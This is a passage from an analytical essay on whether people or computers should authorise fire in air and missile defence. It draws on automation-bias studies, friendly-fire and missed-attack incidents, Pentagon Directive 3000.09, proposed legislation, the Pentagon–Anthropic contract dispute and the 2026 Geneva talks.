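*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a much worse result. In the first experiment, 135 people saw eight pictures in about five seconds, each with a symbol for enemy or ally, and then had to remember which symbol had marked one of them. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Participants' first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases, and their accuracy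 fell to 53.8 per cent. Those figures imply that participants gave way about 53 per cent of the time when they had been right and about 72 per cent when they had been wrong, so they kept only a little ability to tell good advice from bad.

The cadets could compare the aircraft's wings with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory to rely on. An operator who sees a symbol and a few numbers is probably more like Holbrook's participants, and one who can look at a camera image is more like the cadets.

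Soldiers can also trust a computer too little. According to the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), researchers tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real system for choosing targets. They found more distrust than over-trust, especially when a strike might harm many civilians, and the distrust shrank when the system gave reasons. But refusing a strike usually does little harm in the next minute, while refusing to fire at an incoming missile may mean losing the ship, so air defence crews might instead trust the computer too much.

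None of this isolates the effect of time. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did so with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Half of the images had a time limit. The AI improved the results overall, but in about 7 per cent of cases an expert gave up a correct estimate because of the AI's error. Time pressure didn't make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, because experts relied more on the AI when they were hurried. More experienced experts relied on it less, which fits Hawley's complaint about training. With 28 people and a very different task, this is only weak evidence about air defence, and earlier studies of time pressure have had mixed results.

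### What the person knows and the computer doesn't

An operator's approval improves the decision only if the operator has information the computer did not use. An operator who sees only the computer's label and the track's speed and height has nothing new to add, so the approval only causes delay. Hawley describes the crew's part in identification as supplying outside information and context. The operator may have heard from a controller that a damaged jet is returning without a working transponder, or may know that a strike has just ended and the aircraft are due back.

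Some of this could go into the computer. Software can search a flight schedule faster than a person can. The operator's advantage is in knowing things that came by voice or that nobody has typed in yet.

As a rough guess, an operator needs a second or two to use information they already know, 15 seconds to find a flight on a list, and 30 to 60 seconds to radio a controller, who has to find the track and answer. A ship's crew with 80 seconds against a subsonic missile could make one such call. A crew with 19 seconds against a supersonic missile could just about check a list, and a crew with 14 seconds against a ballistic missile could use only what it already knew. An approval given in ten seconds therefore depends almost entirely on what the crew learned in its briefing.

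Beliefs formed before the alarm can also be wrong, as when the cruiser Gettysburg's crew thought all the friendly jets had landed. Sources that agree can be wrong too. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls authorising fire as an American platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, after radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team had all pointed to the same enemy. His men fired at the wrong place, and two of his own Rangers were wounded.

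Ramos wants people to make lethal decisions in ground combat, but he accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the air, where he thinks sensors can easily tell objects apart. He is probably right about an empty sky over open ocean, but too optimistic about a sky in which jets return to base among drones and missiles.

### Approval compared with veto

Against one target, an approval that takes 10 seconds and a veto with a 10-second countdown delay the shot equally. They differ in what happens if a distracted or undecided operator does nothing. With an approval step, the system holds fire and a missile may get through, whereas with a veto the system shoots and a friendly crew may die.

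Research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people blame harm from inaction less than harm from action. If crews feel the same way, an approval step will make them slow to fire and a veto will make them slow to stop a shot. This is an inference, because none of these experiments tested a veto.

The other difference appears when many tracks arrive together, because the operator approves tracks one at a time but the countdowns can all run at once. If each check takes 10 seconds, approving twelve tracks takes two minutes. If twelve 10-second countdowns start together, the operator can check only one track before they end. With 30 seconds, the longest override time on the 1987 Patriot, the operator could check three, so a veto over a large group is close to automatic mode with a delay.

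A person who can only approve or reject a machine's choice can also add little to the decision. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone and had up to seven seconds to choose a response to each emergency. An AI left them six, four, two or only one of the possible actions. People with one action, which they could only accept or reject, made better decisions than the rest. Cutting the choice to four or two made no difference. But the AI never removed the right action, so the gain came from the AI. People with one action rejected it in 22 of 700 decisions, and they felt less responsible for a crash than the others did.

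Combining automatic firing with a human check creates its own risks. Hawley writes that after the Tornado was lost, commanders left Patriot computers in automatic mode but kept the launchers on standby so that a person would get a second look. In his account, this led to the loss of Lieutenant White's F/A-18. The officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" meant only to prepare them, but the first available launcher fired automatically. Radar interference had created a false ballistic missile track, and the interceptor's seeker found the jet instead.

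An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation unfair. White's father said the interceptors flew for less than ten seconds, which left the officer very little time to learn of the launch, doubt it and stop them.

### Attacks that got through

People also fail to respond to real attacks. On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, an Argentine Exocet missile hit the British destroyer HMS Sheffield and killed 20 of her crew. The Royal Navy's board of inquiry found that the officer responsible for air defence had left the operations room, and that the ship's satellite transmissions had blocked the receiver that should have picked up the attackers' radar. Another ship, HMS Glasgow, detected the aircraft and raised the alarm, but there had already been several false alarms, and Sheffield's crew did not act on this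 one or fire any weapons or chaff.

On 17 May 1987 an Iraqi jet fired two Exocets at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The crew had known about the jet for about an hour but did not expect an attack, since Iraqi aircraft often flew over the Gulf to strike ships trading with Iran. The frigate's Phalanx gun stayed on standby. The ship would also have had to turn to use it, because the gun was at the stern and the missiles came from ahead.

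On 28 January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding dozens. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) reported two unnamed officials' preliminary view that the base mistook the attacking drone for an American one returning at the same time, and so did not try to shoot it down.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that keeping a person in the loop sometimes works worse than leaving the person out, and gives ship self-defence as an example. Of the three attacks, the one on the Stark best supports this. If the ship had turned and its Phalanx had been in automatic mode, it might have stopped at least one missile.

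The other two cases are weaker support. Sheffield's crew had not recognised that there was anything to shoot at, so nobody was holding up a shot. At Tower 22 the doubt was about whose drone it was. An automatic system with the same information might also have held its fire, and one that ignored the doubt might have shot down the American drone. But in all three cases the defence needed a person to act and nobody acted in time, which is a risk with any approval step.

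### When the approval step pays

These gains and losses can go into one rule. Keep the approval step when

e × p × F > d × (1 − p) × M

Here p is the chance that a target the computer calls a missile is really a friendly aircraft, e is the share of these errors that the person catches, and F is the loss from shooting down the aircraft. d is the share of real missiles that get through only because the person delayed the shot, and M is the loss from a missile hit.

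Suppose the two losses are equal, the person catches half the errors, and the delay lets through an extra 2 per cent of missiles. When the illustrative battery had its IFF switched off, one alarm in two was a friend. The left side is then 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the right side is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, so the step prevents 25 times as much loss as it causes. With the IFF working, one alarm in a hundred was a friend. The left side falls to 0.005 and the right side rises to 0.0198, so the step causes about four times as much loss as it prevents. The two sides are equal when about one alarm in 26 is a friend.

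A person can also let a missile through by wrongly rejecting a correct label, and d should include those cases. In Holbrook's experiment, participants ended up with the right answer about a third of the time when the robot was wrong, and with the wrong answer about 8 per cent of the time when it was right. One row of the table uses those figures, with 2 per cent added for delay. The table also shows what happens when the losses differ, counting only lives and assuming a missile hit kills 30 people.

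| Situation | Errors caught (e) | Extra missiles let through (d) | Friends among alarms needed for the step to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal losses | 50% | 2% | 4% |
| The friend is an airliner with 200 aboard | 50% | 2% | 0.6% |
| The friend is a fighter with a crew of two | 50% | 2% | 38% |
| Operators like those of Holbrook and colleagues, equal losses | 34% | 10% | 23% |
| Twenty subsonic missiles at once, equal losses | 50% | 28% | 36% |

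The last row comes from the earlier example of a ship with four fire-control channels, where approving each shot left eight more missiles without an interceptor. Against a single subsonic missile, the delay does almost no harm, so d is close to zero and the approval step is worthwhile even if friends are rare, provided the person rejects few real missiles.

The result depends most on quantities that nobody has measured for real crews. If the operator has only the computer's evidence, e is close to zero and the human decision step is never worthwhile. Counting lives also misses part of the loss, since pilots who fear their own side's missiles fly differently, and a ship that survives can go on protecting others.

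The crew may not know p either. A crew that followed this rule without knowing its interrogator had failed would drop the approval step even though the step's benefit was then 25 times its harm.

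## How can people keep control without approving every shot?

Requiring human approval prevents more loss than it causes when enough of the tracks labelled as missiles are really friendly aircraft. That share varies by type of target and from hour to hour, so a crew can require approval for some shots and not others. Most such arrangements let the computer fire under conditions that people set beforehand, which frees them to study the doubtful tracks.

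### Who may fire at what

Human approval helps least against ballistic missiles, because they differ from aircraft in speed, height and path. If one ballistic missile alarm in a thousand comes from a friendly aircraft, then on the earlier assumptions of equal losses, half the errors caught and 2 per cent more missiles let through, the approval step causes about 40 times as much loss as it prevents. A crew could let the computer fire on ballistic missiles without approval and still require it for labels that a jet might trigger, such as "cruise missile" or "anti-radiation missile".

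Hawley makes much the same distinction. He accepts automatic fire against a large ballistic missile attack, where a supervisor who interferes too much could do harm, but his early work on Patriot suggested that automatic fire was unsuitable against aircraft. This arrangement fails if the label is wrong, as in 2003, when a false ballistic missile track led to the loss of the F/A-18.

Commanders can also vary who gives the approval. In an example from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017), the American armed forces' shared doctrine, short-range units may decide to fire on cruise missiles and drones, and individual batteries may decide to fire on ballistic missiles, but a sector commander or someone higher normally decides whether to fire on enemy aircraft. Letting the crew decide saves the time of a radio call, but the crew usually sees less of the sky than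 headquarters does. A new edition of the doctrine came out in April 2023, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations*, so some details may have changed.

Headquarters can save time by letting a battery track a target and prepare to fire while it waits for permission. Headquarters can also stop requiring permission for each target and keep a veto, stepping in only to prevent a mistake or divide targets among batteries. If a battery loses all contact, its commander takes over under the last orders received, so the crew has more freedom to fire while having less information.

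Weapons control status, which runs from *hold* through *tight* to *free*, can differ between ballistic missiles and aircraft, and from one area of the sky to another. American forces generally announce it by voice and chat message rather than over the data link that carries tracks. A unit that misses the message may keep applying the old status.

### Preset limits

Ships with the Aegis combat system can carry out decisions that the crew made days earlier. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019) explains that the crew writes "doctrine statements", if-then rules that the computer applies to each track. A rule can refer to a track's range, bearing, height, course, speed and IFF response, whether it is approaching, and whether it is in the air or on the surface. The crew bases the rules on the threats it expects, and should revise them when the ship moves to another region.

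Such limits protect friendly aircraft that fall outside them, but exclude any missile that nobody foresaw. They can also conflict. Suppose one rule forbids firing into the corridor for returning jets, and another requires firing on any unidentified track within 10 km. Both rules apply to a silent jet 8 km away in the corridor, and its crew's survival depends on which rule takes priority. Montgomery, a US Navy commander, interviewed Aegis operators and concluded that much of their distrust of the system came from not understanding how its rules interact.

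Limiting how long automatic fire stays on may protect friendly aircraft as much as limiting the speed or height of its targets. Suppose a friendly aircraft that meets every criterion for firing strays into the covered sector once every 50 hours on average. Automatic fire has about a 2 per cent chance of meeting one if the crew leaves it on for an hour and a 38 per cent chance if they leave it on for a day. Work (2021), a former deputy secretary of defense, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that Pentagon leaders never fielded LOCAAS, a weapon that would have searched an area for missile launchers and attacked them by itself, because they worried that it might attack the wrong thing, especially over a larger area or a longer search. He adds that Aegis and Patriot can quickly return to human control when friendly aircraft are nearby.

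The US Navy normally adds a physical barrier, a keyed switch called the Fire Inhibit Switch. It disables the missile launchers, so the rules alone cannot start an engagement. Montgomery opens with an invented scene in which a destroyer sails past a disputed reef with the key turned off, and supersonic missiles destroy the ship because its crew reacts too slowly. The scene can't show how often this would happen, but the frigate Stark's gun really was on standby when two missiles hit the ship in 1987. The opposite mistake happened with the 2003 batteries, when an order meant only to prepare the launchers let them fire. The position of a switch therefore has to be obvious to everyone who might rely on it, and moving it to "ready" should never be enough to launch a missile.

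### Groups and countdowns

When an operator approves a whole group at once, the risk to friendly aircraft grows with the size of the group. If each track has a 1 per cent chance of being friendly, independently of the others, a group of twelve has an 11 per cent chance of containing at least one friendly aircraft. The operator therefore has to look for any track that differs from the rest, such as one that flies higher or joined the group late.

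The Joint Chiefs describe a similar shortcut, *formation assessment*, in which a unit identifies one aircraft and applies the result to others flying with it. They warn that it raises the risk of firing on friends and of protecting enemies, and they advise care in deciding how close together tracks must fly to count as one formation.

Department of Defense policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Work explains that under an earlier version, a weapon counted as semi-autonomous if a person had selected the group of targets, even if the weapon then chose among them. His example is a bomb that releases 40 smaller weapons over a group of armoured vehicles. A column of enemy vehicles is easier to recognise as a group than a dozen radar tracks that appeared ten seconds ago.

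Fewer missiles get through if the system fires unless an operator vetoes the shot before a countdown ends than if a person must approve each shot. But the veto doesn't protect friendly aircraft when the operator can't check every track. A crew that realises after launch that its target is a crewed jet can still try to stop the shot by ordering "hold fire", which in the Joint Chiefs' terms means stopping new shots and, if the system can, interceptors already in flight. "Cease fire" stops new shots but lets interceptors in flight carry on.

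People can also stop a mistake from being repeated. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the fault behind the Tornado's loss could have recurred if nobody had been able to stop Patriot. In the illustrative battery with a failed interrogator, about ten friendly aircraft would set off alarms in a week. A crew that stopped after the first loss might save the other nine. This works only if the crew learns of its mistake before the next shot, but Gettysburg fired again about a minute after its first shot.

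CNAS compares the human role to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. A similar limit in air defence might allow four automatic shots and then require a person to renew permission. Four would be too few against a dozen supersonic missiles, so the crew would have to base the limit on the attack they expect.

### Guns as the last layer

Many warships reserve fully automatic fire for a short-range gun. The U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021) describes the Phalanx as an inner layer of defence against missiles that get past the fleet's other defences. The gun detects, evaluates, tracks and engages them by itself, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. NAVSEA, the command that buys and maintains the Navy's ships, says the gun is automated because it must respond faster than a person can. The short range also protects friendly aircraft, since the gun cannot hit a jet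 20 km away however the computer classifies it. The gun also has a manual setting and one that requires human approval to fire, according to The War Zone's *Sailors Talk To Phalanx CIWS As It Targets A 737*.

Friendly ships and aircraft near the defending ship remain at risk. During the 1991 Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode when the battleship USS Missouri fired chaff to confuse an incoming missile. The gun hit the Missouri with 20-millimetre rounds, but nobody was hurt. In 1996 a Japanese warship's Phalanx shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft during an exercise, and the crew survived. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* attributes the accident to human error, although people first suspected the gun. Phalanx guns have since gained cameras, which let operators see what the gun is pointing at if there is time.

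Relying on the Phalanx gun alone would leave no margin. American destroyers had been stopping Houthi missiles at eight miles or more before one came within a mile of the destroyer Gravely in January 2024, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*.

### Buying time and certainty

Other measures improve the evidence or give the crew longer to use it, whether a person or the computer makes the final decision.

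| Measure | Error it reduces | Cost | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridors for returning aircraft | Firing on friends | Longer flights on predictable routes | A damaged jet that can't follow the route, or a battery with an old map |
| Earlier sensors | Both | Aircraft or balloons that must stay aloft | Bad weather, or a lost link to the ship |
| Shared tracks | Both | Compatible equipment and constant alignment | One unit's false label spreading to the rest |
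| Alarms for failed IFF | Firing on friends | Some false alarms and slower fire | No known friends in view to test it on |
| Tighter missile criteria | Firing on friends | More leakers if intelligence is wrong | A missile that behaves in an unexpected way |

Where commanders use corridors, a crew may assume that an aircraft outside them is hostile if nothing else identifies it. An enemy could follow friendly jets home through the corridors, so the Joint Chiefs suggest sending fighters to inspect returning groups. Commanders can also give fighters and missile batteries separate zones. They normally let both operate in the same zone only when they are confident that the missiles won't hit friendly fighters, though they may accept more risk against low-flying cruise missiles.

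A computer could check for IFF failure by querying aircraft the crew already knows are friendly, for example from a data link. Suppose it queries 20 of them and raises an alarm if three or more don't reply. If each reply normally fails 1 per cent of the time, a false alarm comes about once in a thousand tests, or every six weeks with hourly tests. If a fault blocks half the replies, the test catches it almost every time. When the alarm sounds, the system should stop counting a missing reply as evidence of a missile and return to human approval of each shot. The RAF's cockpit warning, recommended after the Tornado's loss, does the same for a single aircraft's transponder. An alarm on the ground would catch faults in the battery's own equipment, but it wouldn't work if the data link also failed, as Gettysburg's did.

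A system can use stricter criteria for firing automatically than for alerting an operator. In the earlier invented example, a jet descending at 280 m/s fell within broad criteria for anti-radiation missiles. Designers could let the computer fire by itself only on objects diving faster than 500 m/s and have it show slower ones to an operator. The system could still respond to a slow missile, though later, and it would fire on the jet only if the operator approved.

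### Jets and missiles arriving together

Suppose twelve missiles approach a ship at 300 m/s, 5 metres above the sea. Four friendly jets, one with a dead transponder, are returning from the same direction at the same speed, in a corridor 300 metres up. The ship has the same radar and four fire-control channels as in the earlier examples. Its radar detects the jets at 92 km, because they fly higher, and the missiles only at 30 km. The crew therefore has almost three and a half minutes to deal with the jet with the dead transponder before any missile appears.

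Under group approval, the jet's safety depends on how the crew uses those minutes. If someone calls a controller and marks the jet as friendly, the operator later approves a group of twelve missiles. If nobody calls, perhaps because the crew believes all the jets have landed, thirteen unidentified tracks close on the ship at the same speed and look alike on a display that doesn't show height. The operator approves them all in 15 seconds, and the ship has enough time left to fire at every one, including the jet.

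With preset limits, the crew lets the computer fire on any track that is below 100 metres, faster than 200 m/s, within 30 km, heading for the ship and silent on IFF. Everything else needs approval. At 30 km the radar in the earlier example measures height to within about 30 metres, so it can easily tell the jet from the missiles. The computer engages the missiles 15 seconds sooner than under group approval, so the first interceptions happen about 3.4 km farther out. The silent jet is too high to meet the limits. When it descends below 100 metres to land on a carrier, it slows to about 70 m/s, which is too slow for the computer to fire on it without approval.

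The limits fail if the silent jet is flying at 30 metres, perhaps because it has been chasing a missile. The radar can't reliably distinguish that height from 5 metres, so the computer will fire on the jet once it comes within 30 km. The jet appears over the horizon at 43 km, so the crew has about 43 seconds to identify it and stop the shot, which might be long enough for a controller to answer.

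If the crew reduced the automatic range to 20 km, they would have about 77 seconds to identify the jet, but the ship could start only 12 engagements instead of 16. That would allow one engagement for each missile and none for a second shot.

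## What do the rules require, and how do governments disagree?

American rules allow a crew to let its computer fire within preset limits. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot.

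### Directive 3000.09

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A Patriot battery that needs an operator's approval to fire is therefore semi-autonomous, and one that fires unless an operator vetoes it is autonomous. An operator can select a particular group, such as one flight of enemy aircraft, but telling the computer to fire on anything that looks like a cruise missile doesn't count as selecting a target, because it specifies only a type.

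The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Air defences are usually exempt because the directive waives this review for operator-supervised weapons that select "materiel targets" in local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks" on crewed platforms or on installations with people in them. Phalanx guns and Patriot batteries in automatic mode appear to fit that description.

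The waiver covers only the senior review. The armed forces must still test the weapon realistically, review its legality and certify that its operators have the training to exercise judgment. A commander who wants to use it beyond these defensive tasks needs specific approval. Judging by Hawley's account of Patriot crews, the training requirement may be the hardest to meet in practice, even though it may be the easiest to certify.

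The directive counts a weapon as operator-supervised if people can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but it sets no minimum time for them to do so. The 1987 Patriot let crews set the override time to zero, and a fast missile that appears late may leave a crew 2 seconds. Nobody can check in that time whether the system has labelled a target correctly, but a person could still switch the system off after one wrong shot. The definition seems meant more to prevent a run of mistakes than to prevent the first one.

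### Is a jet with a pilot "materiel"?

The Pentagon rewrote the defensive exemption between the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) and the 2023 version.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted targets | Any, "with the exception of selecting humans as targets" | "Materiel targets" |
| What the weapon may defend | Crewed installations and platforms | The same, plus drones and uncrewed vessels on operations |
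| Where the weapon may be | On the platform, or defending a fixed installation | Also somewhere else, connected by a network |
| Operator's controls | "Readily understandable" | Also clear about which actions belong to the operator and which to the system |

Michael Horowitz ran the Pentagon office responsible for revising the directive and co-wrote the friend-or-foe experiments on automation bias. He called the revision "not a major policy change" and said the directive prohibits no particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

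Neither version mentions crewed aircraft. Materiel ordinarily means military equipment, which includes a fighter with or without a pilot. On that reading, a supervised system may fire automatically on an attacking enemy jet. The 2012 wording is a little harder to read that way, because even if a computer that selects a radar track is selecting a machine, an officer who knows the machine has a pilot could reasonably think he is selecting a human as a target. The 2023 wording weakens that objection. An airliner isn't military equipment, and attacking one in ordinary civilian use is illegal under either version.

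The wording would probably not have saved the British Tornado in 2003, or the American F/A-18 lost eleven days later. Both aircraft were labelled as missiles, and a missile is materiel on any reading. The exemption depends on how the Pentagon intends to use the weapon, so a system meant for missiles keeps its exemption even if it sometimes hits jets. The directive treats such a shot as an "unintended engagement", which designers must make acceptably rare, but it sets no figure for that either.

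The new line about controls, however, is directly relevant to the F/A-18, which by Hawley's account was lost after an order meant only to prepare the launchers. A console that clearly showed what the system would do next might have prevented the loss.

Extending the exemption to uncrewed vessels is harder to justify. A hit on a vessel with nobody aboard costs money, while a mistaken shot at a jet may kill two people. If only lives count, requiring an operator's approval would then be worthwhile however rare friendly aircraft were, as long as the operator caught some errors. This calculation would change if the uncrewed vessel were guarding a crewed one, because losing it could also put lives at risk.

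### The rules under revision

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary) 90 days to update the directive and told him to review it every year. The deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon appears not to have published an update by early December, though it may have finished one without announcing it.

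The memorandum gives some idea of what the update might contain. It says military AI should be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human veto satisfies that definition, so nothing in the memorandum would move the directive towards requiring human approval of each shot.

Officials have described the existing policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, one said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That phrase usually means that a person approves each shot, and in that sense the claim is wrong, because the directive defines autonomous weapons as ones that fire without further action by an operator and sets out how to get them approved. The official may have meant only that a person always switches the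 system on and answers for the result.

Horowitz told NOTUS that the coming update didn't worry him much, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, fears that removing people from decisions to kill will make it easier to go to war. His argument is stronger for attack than for defence, since an air defence battery fires at things already in the air. But a mistaken defensive shot can also widen a war, especially if it hits an airliner.

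Some of the argument is over definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, thinks an update is enough. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system itself. Air defence illustrates why. A battery whose operator approves every shot counts as semi-autonomous and skips the senior review, yet on the night of the Tornado the decision to fire rested mostly on the computer's label. If operators mostly agree with the computer, requiring their approval differs less in practice from giving them a veto than the current categories imply.

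The Pentagon has changed its doctrine on targeting, the procedures by which American forces decide what to attack. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished revision, which was approved in April. Its report, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, says the revision envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The revision also suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems, while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas. This would not be new for air defence, since Patriot's computer could start an engagement by itself in the 1980s. The change would come in planned strikes, where the target may be a building full of people and speed is a much weaker reason for automation because a commander often has hours to decide.

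### What Congress might add

The Senate Armed Services Committee put its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons into the annual defence bill it approved on 10 June. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the existing review process into law. Systems would need a way for operators to supervise and stop them, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how they selected targets. The text draws partly on *S. 4682* (U.S. Senate, 2026), Senator Mark Kelly's bill on human judgment in the use of force. NOTUS notes that the committee's version still doesn't explain what that judgment would consist of.

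The bill's most useful provision for air defence may be its repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. A record of the friendly aircraft that crews nearly fired on would begin to show how often real operators catch a wrong label. Another section would have the Pentagon study whether using AI erodes soldiers' skills, as automation did to Patriot crews.

Testing is a weak point. The bill relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose proposed budget the administration has cut by two-thirds, according to Liang. Congress's audit office asked officials on 10 of the more than 300 Pentagon AI projects about the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials on four projects reported requirements that weren't aligned with those principles, and officials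 on three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. Ten is a small sample, and some projects were at an early stage. But an air-defence classifier needs that monitoring, because a new missile or a change in traffic can make its test results unreliable.

Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* keeps the defensive exemption for time-critical and saturation attacks, except where the weapon's engagement zone covers densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure. In those cases, officials would have to certify that the system can tell military targets from civilians and civilian objects.

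The effect would depend on range. A gun that reaches 2 km covers about 13 square kilometres, which is often empty sea. A missile battery that reaches 70 km covers about 15,000, which on land will usually include a town. Most long-range land batteries would therefore need the review, but a warship far from shore would not. The review would help airliners near cities but not carrier pilots like those Gettysburg fired on, because the exception depends on whether civilians are on or near the route of fire, not on the number of friendly jets. Schiff's bill also says that tests "may" examine whether operators have enough time to judge and can reject the computer's advice. Requiring tests to examine this would probably do more good than any definition of judgment.

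None of this is law. The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, and in mid-November Congress still had to negotiate a final bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) lists spending and Iran as the hardest points, and Democrats will control both chambers from January. The Pentagon is going ahead with a command for autonomous warfare, which the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced, according to C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports that support for the command in the bill looked doubtful in early December.

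### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Missile defence also became the test case in a dispute over who sets the limits on the US government's use of AI. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, did not allow the government to use its models for autonomous weapons or for surveillance of American citizens. The Pentagon wanted a contract permitting all lawful uses.

In December 2025 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's rule on autonomous weapons would make it refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and its models could stop them. *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) gives two accounts of the answer. People familiar with the administration said Amodei told the Pentagon to check with Anthropic during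 the attack. People familiar with the company's view said it offered an exception for missile defence. A spokesman called the first account "patently false" and said every draft of the contract language Anthropic proposed would have allowed missile defence.

On 24 February 2026 Amodei told Hegseth that Claude could be used to automate missile defence. No transcript of the meeting is public, so outsiders can't say which account is right. The drafts would be better evidence of what the company was prepared to sign than anyone's memory of the meeting.

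Michael's scenario allows 90 seconds to respond, and it does show that there would be no time to phone a supplier or involve its lawyers. With the interceptor assumed in the earlier examples, a crew would have about 48 seconds to approve one shot. Permission therefore has to be given before the attack, which both sides say they wanted.

The scenario is a much weaker argument for autonomous weapons generally, because it is the easiest case. An incoming warhead has no crew, and its speed alone rules out a jet. The remaining reason for a human check is that the track might be false, like the one Hawley blames for the loss of the F/A-18, and that a person might notice within 48 seconds. The scenario also includes no other aircraft, so a subsonic cruise missile flying among returning jets would be a fairer test, and it would usually leave more time to decide.

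It also isn't clear what Claude would do in those 90 seconds. Air-defence computers have calculated intercepts and launched missiles for decades without language models. A general-purpose model might help write the software, plan where batteries go or summarise warnings, and much of that work happens days or months before a launch.

Even the Pentagon's own rules might not exempt the scenario from senior review. The defensive exemption covers *local* defence of installations and crewed platforms. A shield for the whole country, with interceptors in orbit, may not be local, though the 2023 reference to networked defence leaves room to argue that it is. If the exemption doesn't apply, the system needs the senior review, and one of the three officials who must approve it before development is the under secretary for research and engineering, Michael's own post.

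The Pentagon's better argument, which doesn't depend on hypersonic missiles, is that a list of permitted uses has to anticipate every case. "You can't lead tactical ops by exception," an official told Albergotti. Anthropic's phrase, "missile defense and similar uses", leaves unclear, for example, whether the model may help label a track that could be a cruise missile or a jet, or help fire on the bomber that launched the missile. A commander can't wait for a company to interpret its contract, and many people who dislike the Pentagon's policy would still rather have elected governments than suppliers write it.

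Anthropic's best argument is that "lawful" is a loose limit, because the law doesn't say how much human judgment a weapon needs and the Pentagon can rewrite the policy that does address it. A supplier that thinks its product isn't fit for a task has a reason to keep a limit on that task in the contract. Albergotti cites an argument from the legal site Lawfare that Congress should settle the question, rather than Anthropic and the Pentagon.

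The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, and an appeals court had upheld the decision by 1 October, C4ISRNET reported. The June memorandum told agencies to ensure that no company can block or disable an AI system that American forces depend on. This addresses the risk of a supplier cutting off an air defence battery during an attack, but it doesn't help the crew decide whether the battery has identified a target correctly.

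### Geneva

Governments have the same disagreements. In November 2026, more than 120 countries met in Geneva to negotiate on autonomous weapons under a UN convention that restricts particular conventional weapons. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that nearly 100 of them wanted binding rules quickly. The United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, and because the convention works by consensus, a few objectors can block a treaty. The conference agreed to spend two more years on proposals, which may or may not be binding.

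The International Committee of the Red Cross wanted governments to draft binding rules within a year. Its proposed rules would ban the use of autonomous weapons against people and otherwise restrict them to military objectives. Firing automatically on an incoming missile would meet both conditions, because the missile is a military objective with nobody in it. An enemy fighter is also a military objective, but whether the ban applies depends on whether shooting at an aircraft counts as using a weapon against the person flying it. The Pentagon's 2012 wording raised the same question, which its 2023 wording mostly avoided.

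The Red Cross has also proposed allowing autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians, and limiting how long and over what area they operate. Applied strictly, the civilian condition would be a serious problem for the many batteries that defend cities. Ukraine's civilians are safer with automatic defences against drones than without them, even if falling wreckage sometimes hurts people. A workable treaty would need something like the American exemption, perhaps with Schiff's extra review.

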